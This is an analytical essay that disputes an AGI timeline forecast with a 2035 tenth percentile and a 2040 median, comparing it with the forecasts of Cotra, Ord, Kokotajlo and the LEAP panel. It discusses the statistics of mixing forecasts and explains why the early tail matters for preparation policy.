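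A 2035 tenth percentile is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He also thought it quite unlikely that AI would then need more than five years to match top experts at nearly everything, once it was also improving chip design and production. If "quite unlikely" means 20%, these two judgements alone imply a 48% chance of top-expert AI by January 2035. Halstead assumed that nobody deliberately slows progress. Someone who expects strict regulation could defend a lower figure, but it would take a lot of regulation to reduce 48% to 10%.

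Many arguments for caution don't support a figure as low as 10%. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant argues that AGI is not extremely likely to arrive within ten years. That is a good argument against an estimate of 90%, but not against one of 30% or 40%.

If METR's measurements are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, they are a weak reason to expect it in 2029, but doubting them is not evidence that it will come after 2035. Scott Alexander calls this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten. People notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they can go on believing whatever they believed before. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 1.3% until 2035 needs some positive evidence that it is far away. Paul Christiano wrote in March 2026 that there are no longer strong quantitative indicators of this kind, and that AI transforming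 the world in one to four years would be consistent with existing trends.

### Objections from people who expect it later

From the other side, the median looks too early and the late tail too thin. The lognormal curve leaves a 7% chance that AGI comes after 2050 and less than 1% that it comes after 2060. That is very confident for someone whose main argument is that important abilities are missing. Researchers who don't know how to build something usually can't say they will almost certainly build it within 23 years.

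The LEAP panel's forecast gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, once the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century is included. It leaves about 64% of its probability after 2048. A forecaster who gives the panel a weight of one in six must therefore put about 10% of their own probability after 2048, even if all the rest falls earlier. With any more weight on the panel, they can't keep a ninetieth percentile of 2048.

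The forecaster can answer this by using the constant-hazard column, which leaves 15% of the probability after 2050. But even that figure assumes the yearly chance stays at 11% throughout the 2040s, long after the boom in spending has ended. If the chance fell to 4% a year from 2040, a third of the probability would remain in 2050 and the ninetieth percentile would be around 2080.

The objections from the two sides are compatible. Someone can think that AGI has much more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2035 and much more than a 7% chance of arriving after 2050, even while agreeing with the 2040 median.

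### Cotra's forecast with the same median

In 2022, for example, Cotra's median was also 2040, but she gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, compared with 17% to 20% in the disputed forecast. She gave it a 60% chance by 2050, compared with 85% to 93%. She noted that her probability rose from 10% to 60% over about 24 years, compared with 32 years in her previous forecast.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* implied a 23% chance that transformative AI would arrive between 2036 and 2040 if it had not come before then, and one reader thought even that was high. The equivalent figure for the disputed forecast is 38% or more. Readers also noticed a strange dip in the paper's forecast, which added only five percentage points between 2026 and 2030 but twenty in the next six years.

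Cotra replied that a peak of this kind makes sense during a boom in spending. She expected the boom to end in the 2040s or 2050s, once developers were paying tens of billions of dollars for training.

This reasoning does little to support the disputed forecast. Spending passed tens of billions of dollars a year well before the 2040s, so the boom Cotra had in mind has come early. A forecaster using her argument today would put the higher probability in the late 2020s, when developers are adding compute fastest.

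Cotra's forecast also shows how four years without transformative AI should change a broader distribution. She gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest, with no other new evidence, moves her median from 2040 to about 2045 and puts the tenth percentile at about 2031. So even someone who updated her old forecast only because transformative AI hadn't arrived, ignoring the faster-than-expected progress since then, would have a tenth percentile earlier than 2035.

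### Ord's argument for broad forecasts

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years.

| Forecast | Tenth percentile | Median | Ninetieth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disputed forecast, lognormal | 2035 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Ord, early 2026 | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
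| Cotra, 2022 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |

Epoch AI estimated the last figure in Cotra's row from the probabilities she stated. Daniel Kokotajlo's row is his curve for top-expert ability, and in April he and his colleagues moved their median dates for that milestone earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, yet he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast a little but is a far better summary than "four years".

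Ord gives two reasons for a broad forecast. First, many well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that their peers understand the question better than they do. Second, many of those peers already have broad forecasts. He suggests that a reasonable approach would be to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, which overlapped a great deal despite their different medians.

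Not all statistical results on mixing forecasts in this way support Ord. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that if two different forecasts are each well calibrated, any mixture of them is not. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the mixture is too wide, by an amount that grows with the forecasters' disagreement.

Well-calibrated forecasters who disagree must know different things. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2032 and another in 2044, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of eight years. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has a standard deviation of ten years. But if the two rely on separate evidence and started with no strong views, someone who knew all of it would estimate 2038 with a standard deviation of under six years. In that case, disagreement is a reason to become more certain,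 because each forecaster has evidence the other lacks.

Ord supports a wide distribution by noting that the experts come from different fields and bring different insights and evidence. But mixing such different forecasts makes the result too wide. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) explains that averaging the forecasters' dates at each percentile gives a narrower distribution. According to the 2024 paper, that method also tends to come out too wide when the original forecasts are well calibrated, though less so than mixing.

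Mixing works better when the individual forecasters are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes evidence that a mixture of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. Some AI forecasters have been overconfident, as the tournament participants were about the price of computing, but there is too little data to say how common this is.

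A better defence of Ord's conclusion is that AGI forecasters mostly have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. They have all seen METR's chart and the reports of AI failing to run a café, but some think success at coding will carry over to messier work and others don't. If it does carry over, AGI may come by 2030, and if it doesn't, AGI may take until the 2040s. There is no particular reason to expect a date halfway between. A person who can't tell which view is right should mix the two forecasts and accept the wide range that results. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update similarly thought the arguments on every side seemed weak enough for everybody to be wrong at once.

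So an expert doesn't always have to widen their forecast when others disagree. Kokotajlo's interval already includes the medians of Ord, Cotra and Erdil, and he has explained why he puts more weight on the early years. Someone with private evidence, such as a researcher who has used an unreleased model, may also have good reason to keep a narrower forecast than the field's.

That excuse doesn't apply to the disputed forecast, at least as people usually state it. Its 80% interval starts after the medians of Kokotajlo (2030), Patel (2032) and Alexander (2034), and ends before the LEAP panel's. Kokotajlo's curve gives about a 70% chance of AGI by the start of 2035. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10% can give Kokotajlo's view a weight of at most one in seven, and only if everything else they believe rules out AGI before 2035. Giving Alexander's forecast a weight of one in five would account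 for the whole 10%.

### Why the early tail matters for preparation

Suppose a government wants to train inspectors and write emergency plans before AGI arrives, and this takes four years. It needs to know the chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2030, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

An equal mixture of a fast trend-based forecast and the LEAP panel's forecast has the same 2040 median as the disputed forecast, but its tenth percentile is 2029. The mixture gives an 18% chance that AGI arrives before the inspectors are ready. The disputed forecast gives a 5% chance with constant hazards and about 0.1% with the lognormal curve.

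A precaution that helps only if AGI comes early is worth paying for if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that AGI comes early, L is the loss the precaution would prevent and c is its cost. With p at 18%, the government should act if the loss is more than about six times the cost. At 5% the loss has to be 20 times the cost, and at 0.1% about 1,000 times. Three forecasts with the same median can therefore recommend very different policies.

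Ord compares a minister who ignores the early tail to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts give the volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, but the mayor carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about AI will clear up until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be available.

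The early tail also deserves extra weight because society will be less prepared if AGI comes early. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will in ten years, so each person's work now may do more good. Patel also considers dangerous superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough that preparing for it makes sense, even though his median for human-like learning on the job is 2032.

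Long projects depend much less on the early tail. Ord thinks a new book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A ten-year project, such as building a new field of research, would have a 71% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives under the disputed forecast with constant hazards, and about a 59% chance under the mixture. That difference would rarely change a decision, because the best long project is often several times as valuable as the next best option.

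Ord worries that people who work full-time on AI risk may already be going beyond insurance and betting on an early date. Plans that suit 2028 could fail in 2035, because by then the United States will have held two presidential elections, today's leading companies may have collapsed, and China's chip industry may have caught up. People who staked their credibility on warnings about 2027 may also find that nobody listens to them by then. A government or foundation can fund work for both early and late arrival, with more funding for the early years than their probability alone would justify. To decide how much more, it needs the probability that AGI will arrive in each of the next few years, which neither a median nor a tenth percentile provides.
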